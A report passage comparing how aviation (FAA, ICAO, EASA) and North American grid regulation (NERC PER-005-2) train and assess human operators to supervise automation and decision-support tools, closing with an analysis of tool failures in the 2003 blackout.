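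For the same reason, the FAA discourages airlines from ranking automation by level, as ICAO's behaviour 3.5 does. Pilots can combine the systems in many ways. An aeroplane with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off is not clearly at a higher or lower level than one with the opposite settings. The FAA prefers to teach which combinations suit which situations.

It recommends that airlines train their crews to:

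- interpret and anticipate modes, and know what to do about an unexpected one
- prevent, recognise and recover from states in which the automation is doing something the pilots didn't intend
- handle failures of the automation, including failures of the sensors that feed it
- find and correct errors in the data that people or systems put into it

The last two are useful to grid trainers because they deal with automation that works normally on bad information. The circular cites a 2015 IATA document in which pilots in one sample hadn't noticed 44% of such input and usage errors. The FAA's main remedy is the reasonableness check, in which pilots compare a result with what they already know. For example, a crew that expects to start down from 36,000 feet about 108 miles out would question a computed figure of 60 miles. If time allows, the FAA suggests checking the figure against other sources.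 If not, the crew can fall back on a simpler and more conservative choice.

The FAA also recognizes the practical limits of calling out mode changes. Some airlines have found that crews who call out every change do it well until they get busy, and then stop. Some have therefore told crews to call out all unexpected changes, but expected ones only at critical moments such as a go-around. An instructor at one of these airlines would hear fewer calls, but each would be better evidence that the pilot was monitoring.

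The FAA's website still listed *Flightpath Management* as active in October 2025, and the 2017 version of *Advanced Qualification Program* in March 2026.

### What a task-based requirement misses

The FAA has written an explicit automation requirement into its task-based rules without adopting a whole competency framework, and grid regulators that use task lists could do the same. A hypothetical one-line equivalent of the private pilot's third action would require a system operator to state, whenever asked, how old the data behind a forecast are and when the next update is due. An assessor could check the answer on the spot.

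An operator could meet such a requirement and still trust a bad forecast. The private pilot's five actions cover what the automation is doing but not whether its information is right. An operator might correctly report that a forecast is ten minutes old without noticing that it is 3,000 megawatts too low. To cover such errors, the requirement would need something like the FAA's reasonableness check.

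A single test is also a small sample. Suppose an operator misses one in four unexpected faults. A test with one fault would pass this operator 75% of the time. With three independent faults spread over different tasks, the chance of catching at least one miss is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The FAA warns that familiar hand-flown exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and suggests adding unexpected ones.

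Pass marks on separate tasks can also hide a weakness common to all of them. An operator who checks the tools a little too late in six tasks, but never late enough to fail one, passes all six. AQP's reason codes would miss this too if evaluators recorded them only for substandard ratings. A grid company that wanted to keep its task lists could ask assessors to give a reason for every rating and include the supervision of tools among the reasons.

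## Air traffic controllers: a control-room competency model

Air traffic controllers have the aviation job closest to the system operator's. They work shifts in a control room and direct aircraft only by giving instructions, which the pilots read back. Software shows them where the aircraft are and predicts where they will be, and at some centres it also suggests an order for arrivals. A controller usually has minutes to deal with a developing problem, as a grid operator often does with an overloaded line. ICAO also has a competency framework for controllers, but it handles automation differently from the pilots' framework.

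### Ten competencies, none for automation

ICAO publishes the controllers' competency framework in Doc 9868, the same document that contains the pilots'. Training organisations don't have to use it, but those that choose competency-based training must start from it. The framework has ten competencies: situational awareness, traffic and capacity management, separation and conflict resolution, communication, coordination, management of non-routine situations, problem solving and decision making, self-management, workload management, and teamwork.

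Pilots have a separate competency for automation and controllers do not. Of the controllers' 96 observable behaviours, twelve concern tools, equipment or system inputs, and they are spread over seven competencies:

| Competency | Behaviours about tools and equipment |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 1.3 Monitor the status of systems and equipment; 1.6 Acquire information from surveillance, flight data and other displays; 1.13 Use tools to monitor and anticipate the situation |
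| Traffic and capacity management | 2.11 Use tools to reduce delays and improve flight profiles |
| Communication | 4.11 Check system inputs and correct them |
| Coordination | 5.5 Coordinate changes in the status of equipment and facilities |
| Management of non-routine situations | 6.7 Detect that a system has degraded; 6.8 Assess the impact; 6.9 Follow the procedures for working in that state |
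| Problem solving and decision making | 7.2 Use tools to query systems when looking for a solution |
| Workload management | 9.8 Select appropriate tools; 9.9 Use automated functions to improve efficiency |

Six of the twelve behaviours are about using tools, five are about whether equipment is working, and one is about what the controller types in. None specifically covers a tool that seems to be working normally but gives a wrong answer. The closest is behaviour 1.12, verifying that information is accurate, which applies to information from any source. Behaviour 9.9 encourages controllers to use automation, but no behaviour covers recognising when they shouldn't.

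None of the behaviours listed under separation and conflict resolution concerns the use of tools, although conflict-detection software affects this competency more directly than any other. A controller can meet behaviour 3.1, "Detects potential traffic conflicts", by studying the radar or by reading an alert.

### Why the tools are spread out

ICAO comes closest to giving an official reason when it says the framework is "independent of the type of equipment in use". The framework is meant to suit a control tower, an approach unit or a centre handling high-level traffic, however the staff there divide the work.

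*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Lauryssen, 2018) describes the fixed syllabuses that ICAO used to publish for controllers. ICAO last issued the one for area radar control in 1979, when controllers worked with cathode ray tubes. Some training academies were still offering courses based on these syllabuses in 2018. Lauryssen is a training expert at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and helped ICAO develop its competency-based material.

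Lauryssen also compares two invented trainees, one at a busy desert airport with parallel runways and the other at a quiet mountain airfield often under snow. They do different tasks to different standards, but both must stay aware of the situation, manage their workload and communicate. A list that named particular equipment would suit one of them badly and soon be out of date for both.

This doesn't fully explain the choice, because the pilots' framework is generic too and still has an automation competency. The difference may lie in the jobs. A pilot can fly by hand or use the autopilot, and choosing between them is a skill. A controller with a conflict-detection tool still decides what to tell the pilots, so using automation is less of a separate activity. Grid operators who use decision-support tools are in much the same position.

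### Tools as conditions

An organisation that adopts the framework specifies its own equipment when it writes its adapted competency model. ICAO's *Manual on Air Traffic Controller Competency-based Training and Assessment* (2016) treats tools, such as surface radar and departure management software, mainly as conditions on the behaviours. A unit might require its controllers to show every behaviour "using all the tools and systems described in the Unit Operations Manual". The tools then apply to every competency, though the wording of most behaviours does not mention them. ICAO issued a second edition in 2022, so some details may have changed.

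Units can also delete behaviours that don't apply. ICAO illustrates this with Wondertree, a fictional approach unit in the mountains with few support tools. Wondertree's model has only five of the twelve tool behaviours in the 2020 framework: monitoring equipment, selecting tools, and the three about degraded systems. The example is older than the framework, so some of the missing behaviours may be later additions. But a grid company could also lose tool behaviours through deletions. Each one might look reasonable to the person editing that competency, and nobody would be responsible for checking how many behaviours remained.

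### How medium-term conflict detection works

The tools in ICAO's examples include medium-term conflict detection, which warns of aircraft likely to come too close to each other, typically up to about twenty minutes ahead. The software takes each aircraft's position and planned route, estimates its speed from its type and the forecast wind, and calculates where it will be from minute to minute. It then compares the predicted paths in pairs. A common minimum separation for aircraft at the same level on radar is five nautical miles.

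Suppose two aircraft at the same level are flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. One is 80 miles from the crossing point and the other is 88. If both hold their speed, they will be closest after ten and a half minutes, when the first is four miles past the crossing point and the second is four miles short of it. They will then be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, miles apart, which is just enough separation.

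If the second aircraft has 12 knots less headwind than forecast, it will arrive a little earlier and the smallest distance between the two will be about 4.2 miles. This modest forecast error turns a legal crossing into a loss of separation. To allow for such errors, designers can make the tool flag any pair predicted to pass within, say, eight miles. That would catch this pair, but also many that were never going to be a problem. Controllers who see many unnecessary warnings may start to dismiss them, like the operator who had seen three false alarms from the contingency analysis.

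The tool also depends on what controllers enter. If a controller tells a pilot by radio to descend to a new level but forgets to enter it in the system, the software may, depending on its design, keep predicting the flight at its old level and miss a conflict at the new one. The equivalent on the grid is a state estimator with an out-of-date record of which lines are in service. Behaviour 4.11, checking system inputs, covers this error well, although ICAO places it under communication, where a grid trainer might not think to look.

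### Teaching controllers a new tool

Controllers learn to use a tool like this through what ICAO calls conversion training, which prepares qualified staff for a change in their systems or procedures. The unit first assesses how the change will affect safety. If the change will hardly affect how well controllers do their job, a briefing is enough (ICAO's example is a new radio frequency). Otherwise they need training, and must be assessed on any theory it includes.

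ICAO expects that a new system will usually change the performance criteria but not the competencies. A controller who starts using conflict detection still has to show situational awareness, but now with an extra display. Training departments can therefore add a tool without redesigning the whole framework.

Trainers also have to consider what controllers need to unlearn. ICAO's example is a type of radar that shows controllers information they used to request from pilots. Controllers have to learn that the information is there and also stop asking for it over the radio. It is harder to decide what they should unlearn when they start using a conflict-detection tool. If they stop scanning for conflicts because the software does it, they save effort but lose the habit that would let them notice its mistakes. A course for new users therefore has to make clear which habits to keep.

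More of ICAO's advice would apply to a grid company introducing a forecasting tool. The software may change between the first course and the day it goes into service, so people who trained early may need an update. The trainees are usually colleagues of the instructors, and some will be uncomfortable about having their weaknesses exposed, so ICAO recommends a delicate, nonjudgmental approach. It also suggests involving controllers early in the project, when they can still influence the design.

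### Assessing a controller who uses the tool

ICAO's example evidence guide describes three stages of progress for each behaviour. For monitoring equipment status (1.3), trainees at the first stage notice only obvious faults and may need help adjusting to them. At the second stage, they notice faults most of the time. At the final standard, they monitor consistently, adjust how they control traffic, and tell the technical supervisor promptly.

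The entry for monitoring traffic shows how an assessor can see some of what a trainee is paying attention to. The trainee opens menus and expands the labels next to aircraft on the radar screen to get more information, and the assessor can watch this without having to prompt the trainee. A grid assessor could similarly watch whether an operator opens the panel that shows when a forecast's weather data was last updated.

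ICAO's example checklist has four grades: not competent, competent in most situations, competent, and above the required competence. The two lower grades count as not competent, and a trainee passes only by achieving every item. This is stricter than the European scale for pilots, on which a pilot graded 2 usually continues to fly. During training, the grades are used only for diagnosis. An oral assessment is an easy way to cover tool failure, but it shows only what the trainee thinks they would do.

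ICAO acknowledges that an instructor can't directly see whether a trainee produced a good sequence of arrivals by planning or by luck. Its solution is for the instructor to observe the trainee many times, since a trainee is unlikely to be lucky every time.

Assessing a controller over many sessions helps rule out luck, but not dependence on a tool. If the software finds every conflict in twenty sessions, a controller who only reads its alerts will handle them all, and so will one who also scans the radar. To tell the two apart, the assessor has to include a conflict that the software misses or take the software away.

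To measure how much controllers rely on a conflict-detection tool, a researcher would need to compare controllers working without it to similar controllers using it when it misses a conflict. In a hypothetical experiment, the tool works well all morning and then misses one. If 18 of 20 controllers without the tool spot the conflict in time, and 12 of 20 with it do, the difference suggests that having the tool made controllers less likely to look. On ordinary traffic, controllers with the tool would probably do better than those without it, because the software is right most of the time. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool would need to know both results.

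### What EASA asks of people who use AI

Europe is also introducing competency-based training for controllers. The European Commission adopted the regulation in October 2025, and EASA's *ED Decision 2026/004/R* (2026) provides the supporting guidance. It aims to ensure that initial training across Europe prepares controllers to handle dense and complex traffic, and to raise the requirements for instructors and assessors.

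EASA's work on artificial intelligence is separate and has so far concentrated on whether the systems can be trusted. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the proposal applies to systems that learn from data and includes guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. A conflict-detection tool that learned from past flights and left decisions to the controller would probably be at Level 1, as would most of the grid's new forecasting tools.

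EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard its output. A grid operator should be able to do much the same with a forecast. But Article 14 applies to the system's design, and a well-designed system can make all of this possible without anyone having learned to do it.

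AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the first proposal as part of a comprehensive framework, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply it to the different areas of aviation. Specific duties for training users would fit better in the second proposal. EASA's terms of reference list controllers, aircrew and training organisations among those the new rules affect. A grid regulator looking for a model syllabus for AI users would therefore find more in ICAO's material on conversion training, which was written for new systems in general.

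In 2026, EASA also consulted on a new issue of its concept paper on AI, which explores future guidance. This issue adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. At Level 3, a competency in supervising tools would therefore apply only to remote users, who may have less information than a person in the room.

### A separate competency or a spread-out one

A grid company could grade the supervision of tools as a separate competency, as in the pilots' framework, or include tool-related behaviours in several competencies, as in the controllers' framework.

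The best argument for spreading tool-related behaviours across the other competencies is that operators use tools as part of other tasks. Checking whether a forecast is plausible is part of knowing the state of the grid, and choosing which alarms to deal with first is part of managing workload. An operator graded separately on tools could come to see the software as a subject apart from running the grid. Spreading the behaviours out also avoids penalising the same mistake twice, since missing a stale forecast would otherwise lower the grades for both tools and situational awareness. It also lets a company replace a tool without changing its list of competencies.

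A separate competency for tools could reveal a weakness that can go unnoticed when tool behaviours are spread across other competencies. Suppose a controller shows all 96 behaviours except five of the twelve about tools: using tools to anticipate traffic, checking inputs, detecting degraded systems, querying systems, and selecting the right tool. Each of the five belongs to a different competency, so the controller still shows 12 of 13 behaviours in situational awareness, 10 of 11 in communication, 9 of 10 in managing non-routine situations, 6 of 7 in problem solving and 8 of 9 in workload management. An assessor using the European pilot scale could fairly say "most" or "almost all" for each. In a single competency containing all twelve tool behaviours, the controller would show 7 of 12, which is "many" at best.

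A trainee has to achieve every item on the example checklist for controllers, so it would catch all five, but it would record them as five unrelated problems. A separate competency also gives somebody the job of designing exercises for it. Wondertree's designers could have removed most of the tool behaviours without anyone deciding that tools didn't matter.

A company could leave the behaviours spread across the competencies but label and count those that involve tools. This would reveal a general weakness with tools without grading the same mistake twice, but only if instructors recorded individual behaviours, which they often don't do for satisfactory performances.

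The choice depends largely on whether supervising tools is one skill or several. If operators who accept an old forecast also tend to accept a bad state estimate, a single grade would measure a real skill and help predict how they will handle the next tool. If the two mistakes are unrelated, a single grade would average them and hide which one needs training. The American airline committee saw crews manage their workload well in one scenario and badly in the next, which is a reason not to assume either answer. A grid company could find out by giving the same operators faults in several tools and checking whether the same people miss them.

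## What North American rules require of grid operator training

A North American grid company that wanted to grade how its operators supervise tools would have to do so within existing rules. The main one is PER-005-2, a mandatory training standard based on a list of tasks. None of its six requirements mentions decision-support tools, but companies have a lot of freedom to choose the tasks and how to test operators on them.

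### Who writes and enforces the rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, a standard becomes mandatory only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees electricity transmission between states, approves it. FERC can order NERC to develop a change, but NERC drafts it, and the industry comments and votes on the draft.

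NERC and its regional partner organisations enforce NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* through audits, spot checks, investigations and companies' reports of their own violations. Canadian provinces make their own enforcement arrangements. In British Columbia, the utilities commission enforces the province's edition of the standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*.

FERC approved the first version, PER-005-1, in November 2010. In its order (Federal Register, 2010), it called the rules a step towards carrying out a recommendation from the investigation of the 2003 blackout. It approved the second version in June 2014, and US companies had to comply from July 2016.

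### "Comprehensive understanding" or a list of tasks

One of the older rules required operators at reliability coordinators to have a "comprehensive understanding" of their area and its interactions with neighbouring areas. Such an understanding is quite close to a competency, since an operator would show it in many tasks. PER-005-1 replaced this requirement with training and verification on specific tasks.

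According to the Federal Register, the utility Dominion welcomed this change because it considered tasks clear and measurable, and "comprehensive understanding" subjective. Three other organisations warned that regulators would find it hard to enforce an understanding the standard no longer mentioned. FERC accepted NERC's explanation that the new requirements covered the old ones.

Dominion had a point, because the old rule had no list of behaviours or grading scale, and two auditors could easily have disagreed about whether an operator's understanding was comprehensive. But FERC's conclusion holds only if someone who can do each task also understands how the whole area behaves. Aviation faced a similar problem in the same years and did the opposite, keeping the broad qualities and listing behaviours for each.

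### The task list and the training built on it

Requirement 1 applies to reliability coordinators, transmission operators (NERC's term for companies that run the lines) and balancing authorities, which keep generation and consumption matched within an area. All three must use a systematic approach to training, which is a cycle of analysing the job, designing, developing and delivering the training, and evaluating it.

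Each company uses a documented method to list the real-time tasks that affect the grid's reliability. It builds its training materials from this list and trains its operators with them. Once every calendar year it must review the list, evaluate the programme and make any needed changes. FERC recommended a Department of Energy handbook on the systematic approach, written mainly for nuclear facilities, but let companies use other methods.

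NERC advises companies to give each task a measurable or observable standard, such as how quickly or accurately the operator must perform it. In one example, the flow on part of the grid has exceeded a limit, and the operator must follow the right procedure to bring it back within limits. An assessor can easily check the final flow, but an operator who worked from an outdated state estimate could reach the same result by luck.

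Requirement 2 puts the same duties on companies that own transmission lines and have control-room staff who can act independently. FERC insisted on this because local control centres in some regions carry out instructions from a central organisation. Three such regions had a combined peak demand of more than 200 gigawatts in 2010, and the first version of the standard didn't cover their local centres.

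### Verifying each operator, at least once

Under requirement 3, a company must verify at least once that each operator can perform every listed task it has assigned to them. A supervisor's check sheet showing the operator's name, the date and the task is enough evidence, and so are the results of a learning assessment. NERC gives this requirement a "high" risk factor and the other five a "medium" one.

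The severity of a violation depends on how many operators have a complete record. At a company with 40 operators, the violation is moderate if 39 (97.5%) have been through every assigned task, high if 35 (87.5%) have, and severe if 27 (67.5%) have. An operator missing one of 80 signatures counts the same as an operator with no signatures. How well operators performed doesn't affect the calculation, because the standard has no grades.

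A company can therefore verify an operator's use of contingency analysis in their first year and never check it again. FERC expects continuing training as part of any systematic approach, but an operator can take a refresher course every year without anyone checking whether they can still do the task.

### When new software counts as a new task

A company must verify its operators again within six months of adding or modifying a task, but not just because it has changed a tool. Suppose its task list includes "identify lines that would overload if another line were lost, and act to prevent it". If the company buys new contingency analysis software, that description is still accurate, so the company could reasonably decide that the task hasn't changed. If the list had named the old software, the purchase would clearly have modified the task. The wording of the list can therefore determine whether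 a new tool leads to new verification. ICAO's conversion training for air traffic controllers avoids this problem because the change of system is itself the reason for the training.

The deadlines also allow long delays. Suppose a company reviews its list on 5 January 2026 and introduces a forecasting tool a week later. The next review could take place as late as 31 December 2027. If the company then adds a task for the tool, it has until the end of June 2028 to verify its operators, who could have been using the tool for nearly two and a half years. This timetable would meet the deadlines for reviewing the list and verifying operators, though a careful company would train its operators before the tool went live.

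### Emergency training and support staff

Requirement 4 covers emergency training with a simulator or similar technology. It applies to companies that control equipment with an interconnection reliability operating limit, a limit whose breach could lead to instability or a cascading blackout. It also applies to companies with protection systems or operating guides for dealing with such breaches. A company that newly meets either criterion has twelve months to comply.

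The 2010 version also required at least 32 hours of emergency training a year. NERC dropped the minimum in the second version, PER-005-2, on the grounds that each company's own analysis should identify the right number of hours. A similar argument against training by hours was made in aviation, but EASA still expects at least 36 simulator hours per pilot over three years. PER-005-2 also doesn't specify how often the emergency training should take place.

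Operators don't have to train on a model of their own grid. When FERC asked about this in 2010, nearly everyone who commented opposed requiring it. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association argued that operators mainly need to understand principles that apply to every system, such as how generators respond to a change in frequency. Portland General Electric estimated that a custom simulator could cost several hundred thousand dollars up front and would need engineers to maintain it. Only the Bonneville Power Administration, which already had custom simulators, wanted to require them. To limit the cost, it suggested building one detailed simulator of a whole interconnection (a network of grids running at the same frequency) that companies could use remotely.

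The argument about common principles is convincing for the physics of the grid but much less so for tools. Frequency behaves much the same everywhere, but one company's forecast display might show the age of its weather data while another's does not. An instructor who wants to plant a realistic fault in a forecast needs a simulator that runs the company's own software or a good imitation of it.

Requirement 5 covers support staff, such as the people who plan outages and calculate operating limits. They must learn how their work affects the tasks on the company's list, but the company doesn't have to verify that they can perform any task. Requirement 6 is similar and applies to dispatchers at power companies who turn the grid operator's instructions into instructions for individual plants.

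The training rules don't seem to cover the people who maintain control-room software. In 2007 FERC told NERC to consider including them. The utility BGE replied that it already trained these staff regularly, and the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, wanted a separate project because these staff have unusual skills. NERC's explanation of requirement 5 mentions outage planners and the people who set limits, but not software staff. An engineer who retrains a demand forecasting model can affect every operator's shift, so this omission will probably matter more as companies adopt machine learning.

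### Certification and what the examination can test

Operators must also pass an examination to earn a personal credential from NERC. The four credentials cover reliability, transmission, balancing, and a combination of balancing, interchange and transmission. Interchange means scheduled transfers of power between areas. A working group of certified operators writes and updates the questions with help from specialists in test design.

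Operators keep their credential by completing continuing education every three years and don't have to retake the examination. The required totals have long been 200 hours for the reliability credential, 160 for the combined one and 140 for each of the others, each including 30 hours of simulation. NERC approves the organisations that provide the courses, so an approved provider could presumably offer a course on judging forecasts.

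The examination tests knowledge of the job and of NERC's standards, some of which involve tools. For example, one standard requires transmission operators to make sure that someone assesses the condition of the grid at least every 30 minutes, which companies usually do with state estimation and contingency analysis. A candidate could face questions about what such tools do. But operators from many companies take the same examination, so it can't measure how well a candidate uses their own company's software.

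### PER-005-2 and competency-based training compared

For CBTA, the table uses the European version of evidence-based training for airline pilots, because its rules are the most detailed.

| | PER-005-2 | CBTA for airline pilots in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Tasks listed by each company | Nine competencies, each with observable behaviours |
| Evidence of proficiency | A record that the operator can perform each assigned task | Behaviours seen across several scenarios |
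| Grading scale | None | Five grades for each competency |
| Frequency | Once, and again within six months of a new or modified task | Normally two simulator modules a year |
| Assessor standards | None stated, though FERC considers competent training staff an implied requirement | Yearly concordance training and regular checks that instructors agree |
| Use of data | The company evaluates its programme yearly and keeps records for auditors | The airline uses grades to tailor each pilot's training and find trends |

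The differences in the second, third and fourth rows probably matter more than the one in the first row, which gets the most attention. PER-005-2 and the American airlines' Advanced Qualification Program both start with a task analysis, but the airlines also rate their pilots repeatedly on a scale. A grid company could do the same and keep its task list.

The rule on assessors is weaker than it used to be. An earlier standard explicitly required training staff to be competent both in operating the system and in teaching, though it didn't cover grading. PER-005-1 left this requirement out. FERC decided that it was inherent in a systematic approach to training, and NERC agreed to consider making it explicit again, but it does not appear in the requirements of PER-005-2.

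### What a company could do under the current standard

The simplest step would be to add tool supervision to the task list. A company could write a task such as "before acting on a demand forecast, confirm that its inputs are current and compare it with recent demand". The requirements for training, yearly review and verification would then apply to that task.

Adding the task to its list would create a legal risk for the company. It would then have six months to verify every operator assigned to the task, and missing even one would be a violation. A company that never lists the task avoids this risk, so the standard gives companies some reason to keep their lists short, and especially to leave out skills that are hard to verify.

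A company could instead leave its task list unchanged and add behaviours to the performance standards of existing tasks. NERC allows a standard to describe the quality of the work as well as its speed or accuracy. The standard for relieving an overloaded line could include checking the age of the state estimate before choosing an action. Assessors would then look for the same check in several tasks, much as instructors look for automation behaviours throughout a flight. The company would still have to decide whether it had modified the tasks and so needed to verify everyone again.

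The best argument for grading under the current rules is FERC's explanation in the Federal Register that an individual training plan should address the gap between the skills a task requires and the operator's competency to carry it out. A grade for each operator, with notes on the missing behaviours, would show the company where that gap is, whereas a signature on a check sheet shows only that the operator once met the standard.

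The emergency sessions in requirement 4 are well suited to seeded errors, since the standard doesn't prescribe the scenarios. The company could then use the results in its yearly evaluation of the programme, for which NERC accepts instructors' observations and learning assessments as evidence. It would be sensible to remove operators' names first, because operators who expect an auditor to read about their mistakes have the same reason to be guarded as pilots who fear for their licence.

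A company could also do all of this outside the official programme, as a voluntary assessment. That would avoid the extra legal risk, but auditors would have no reason to ask about it, and the company could drop it whenever it was short of staff.

### What would need a new standard

A company can on its own adopt a competency, a common grading scale, a fixed interval between verifications and a minimum level of agreement between assessors, but only a change to the rules could require every company to do so. Requiring training for the people who maintain the models would probably need a rule change too.

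Comparing companies' training would be difficult without a common measure. In 2009 NERC told FERC that operators' performance in real emergencies would not be a useful measure of training because emergencies are rare. When FERC asked the following year how to measure the effect of the training standard itself, NERC said it was working on performance measures for its standards in general. One utility, NorthWestern, suggested testing operators in simulators on a standard set of problems. Most others thought that measures were unnecessary or not feasible, and FERC accepted that they might be impractical for this standard.

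NorthWestern's suggestion is worth reconsidering now that operators use more software. Suppose five companies gave a total of 200 operators the same exercise, with the same fault in a forecast, and 130 of them (65%) noticed it. If 160 of the 200 noticed a comparable fault a year later, that would be some evidence that training had helped, although the second fault might have been easier to spot. The companies would all need simulators that could run the exercise, which makes Bonneville's idea of a shared simulator more attractive.

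Changing the rules takes time. FERC first told NERC to extend training to local control centres in March 2007, and the requirement took effect in the United States in July 2016, more than nine years later. Mitchell reports in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that, to speed up the process, NERC's board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026, including a twice-yearly review of priorities for new standards. Mitchell, chief of staff at one of the regional organisations that enforce the standards, mentions new types of generation and very large customers among the risks behind the reform, but not AI tools in control rooms. A proposal on supervising those tools might therefore have to wait behind more urgent projects.

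### AI guidance and the European rules

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. White papers are only advisory, so it did not change what PER-005-2 requires of operator training.

European law is more explicit about tools. Regulation 2017/1485, the EU's guideline on operating the transmission system, requires each transmission company to train and certify its control-room staff. The training must cover the systems they use on the job and behavioural skills such as managing stress, but the regulation has no common grading scale. The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk AI includes safety components used in managing the electricity supply, so a tool that recommends emergency switching could fall into this category more easily than an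 ordinary demand forecast. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act doesn't define competence in overseeing AI, so grid companies will have to decide how to recognise it in their own operators.

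## The 2003 blackout: what an assessed competency could have caught

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio left an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without electricity, in parts of the United States for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute from logs, interviews and recorded telephone calls. The blackout is a good test case because operators in two control rooms relied on tools that had stopped working properly.

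Three of the pilot behaviours translate easily to a control room. Monitoring the automation (3.6) becomes noticing that a tool has stopped working, checking information for gross errors (7.4) becomes cross-checking it against an independent source, and changing the level of automation in good time (3.5) becomes falling back on another method.

### A state estimator that nobody restarted

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator gave a result with an unacceptably large error because its model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a contingency analysis by 13:07. While looking for the cause of the error, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot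 to switch it back on before going to lunch.

At about 14:40, MISO discovered that the estimator had stopped. By then it had missed about 18 runs. The missing behaviour was noticing that a tool had stopped, which anyone could have done by checking the time of the latest estimate.

The estimator then failed again because the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped at 14:02 but was still in service in the model. At 15:09 an engineer identified this line as the likely problem, but a MISO operator wrongly replied that it was working. The engineer kept trying for about 20 minutes before MISO telephoned PJM, the reliability coordinator for that line, and learned that it was out. Calling PJM earlier would have been a simple cross-check. MISO had no new contingency analysis until 15:41, just as FirstEnergy was losing its third major line.

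### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm software had stalled, so operators heard and saw no new alarms. The control system still collected valid measurements and let them open and close breakers.

According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect a fault, when scores of routine alarms would normally have printed. If 60 alarms normally arrived at random over 90 minutes, the chance of silence in a given ten-minute period would be $e^{-60\times10/90}$, or about 1 in 800. Real alarms come in clusters, so long silences are more common. Even so, an attentive operator might have become suspicious by 14:30, 35 minutes before FirstEnergy lost its first major line.

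There were other signs. At 14:32 scheduling staff remarked that the totals on their screens hadn't updated after a change. The main alarm server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds, and several paper charts showed flat lines. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this.

One operator's log does have an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. If the operator wrote it at the time, somebody had noticed the fault and not passed it on. An assessor would grade that as a weakness in communication, not in monitoring.

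### The telephone calls

At 15:05 the Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its power moved to other lines. Hanna–Juniper hit a tree at 15:32, and Star–South Canton tripped for good at 15:41, also because of a tree. Meanwhile, people outside the control room were telephoning FirstEnergy with partial information about what was happening, including staff at American Electric Power (AEP), which ran the neighbouring grid.

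| Time | Caller | Message | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star–South Canton had tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators had seen nothing; they discussed the call at 14:51 but didn't pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at its end confirmed the trip | An operator saw no problem because there had been no alarms |
| From 15:35 | Power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders | Operators suspected local distribution or another company's grid |
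| 15:36 | MISO | Losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line | MISO didn't yet know that Hanna–Juniper had already tripped, and FirstEnergy's operators didn't either |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree had caused a fault on Eastlake–Juniper (in fact Hanna–Juniper) | An operator could see power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper |
| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis–Star seemed to be overloaded | Operators couldn't confirm it and thought AEP had lost lines |

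The operators did check some of these reports, but at 14:32 and 15:19 they checked them against the alarm system, which had failed, so the absence of alarms confirmed nothing. The line display wouldn't have shown the trip at 14:32 either, because the line had already reconnected and would have looked normal. The useful question was why FirstEnergy had received no alarm for a trip that AEP had recorded. By 15:19, searching the displays would also have revealed that Harding–Chamberlin was out.

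At 15:42 an operator finally told the information technology (IT) staff that the control system had "something seriously sick". Three minutes later the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the grid. FirstEnergy then sent staff to substations to report on equipment directly, a reasonable but late fallback. It never declared an emergency or began cutting off customers.

Smaller lines had been tripping since 15:39 as they took on the power the lost lines had carried. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line tripped, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. Within about six minutes much of the north-east had lost power.

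### What better operators could have changed

If operators had noticed by 14:30 that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays manually and warned MISO and AEP. NERC concludes that operators who knew about the failure could have detected the Harding–Chamberlin outage shortly after 15:05. They would also have taken the callers more seriously.

An early warning would have been valuable because each lost line increased the amount of demand that had to be cut. The task force modelled cutting 500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, and then another 500 MW. This might not have saved Star–South Canton, which a tree had already damaged, but the modelling indicated that it would have prevented the later loss of Sammis–Star. Just before Sammis–Star tripped, operators would have needed to cut 1,500 MW, more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that day.

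Even a skilled operator would have struggled to make such a cut. FirstEnergy had few breakers that operators could open remotely to cut off customers, so a large reduction meant sending people out. Staff at AEP and PJM, whose alarms were working, didn't find a solution either. They began arranging a 350 MW reduction in power trades across the area, but investigators later found it would have made little difference. Good supervision of the tools would have given FirstEnergy more time but might not have prevented the blackout.

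### What no operator's grade would have fixed

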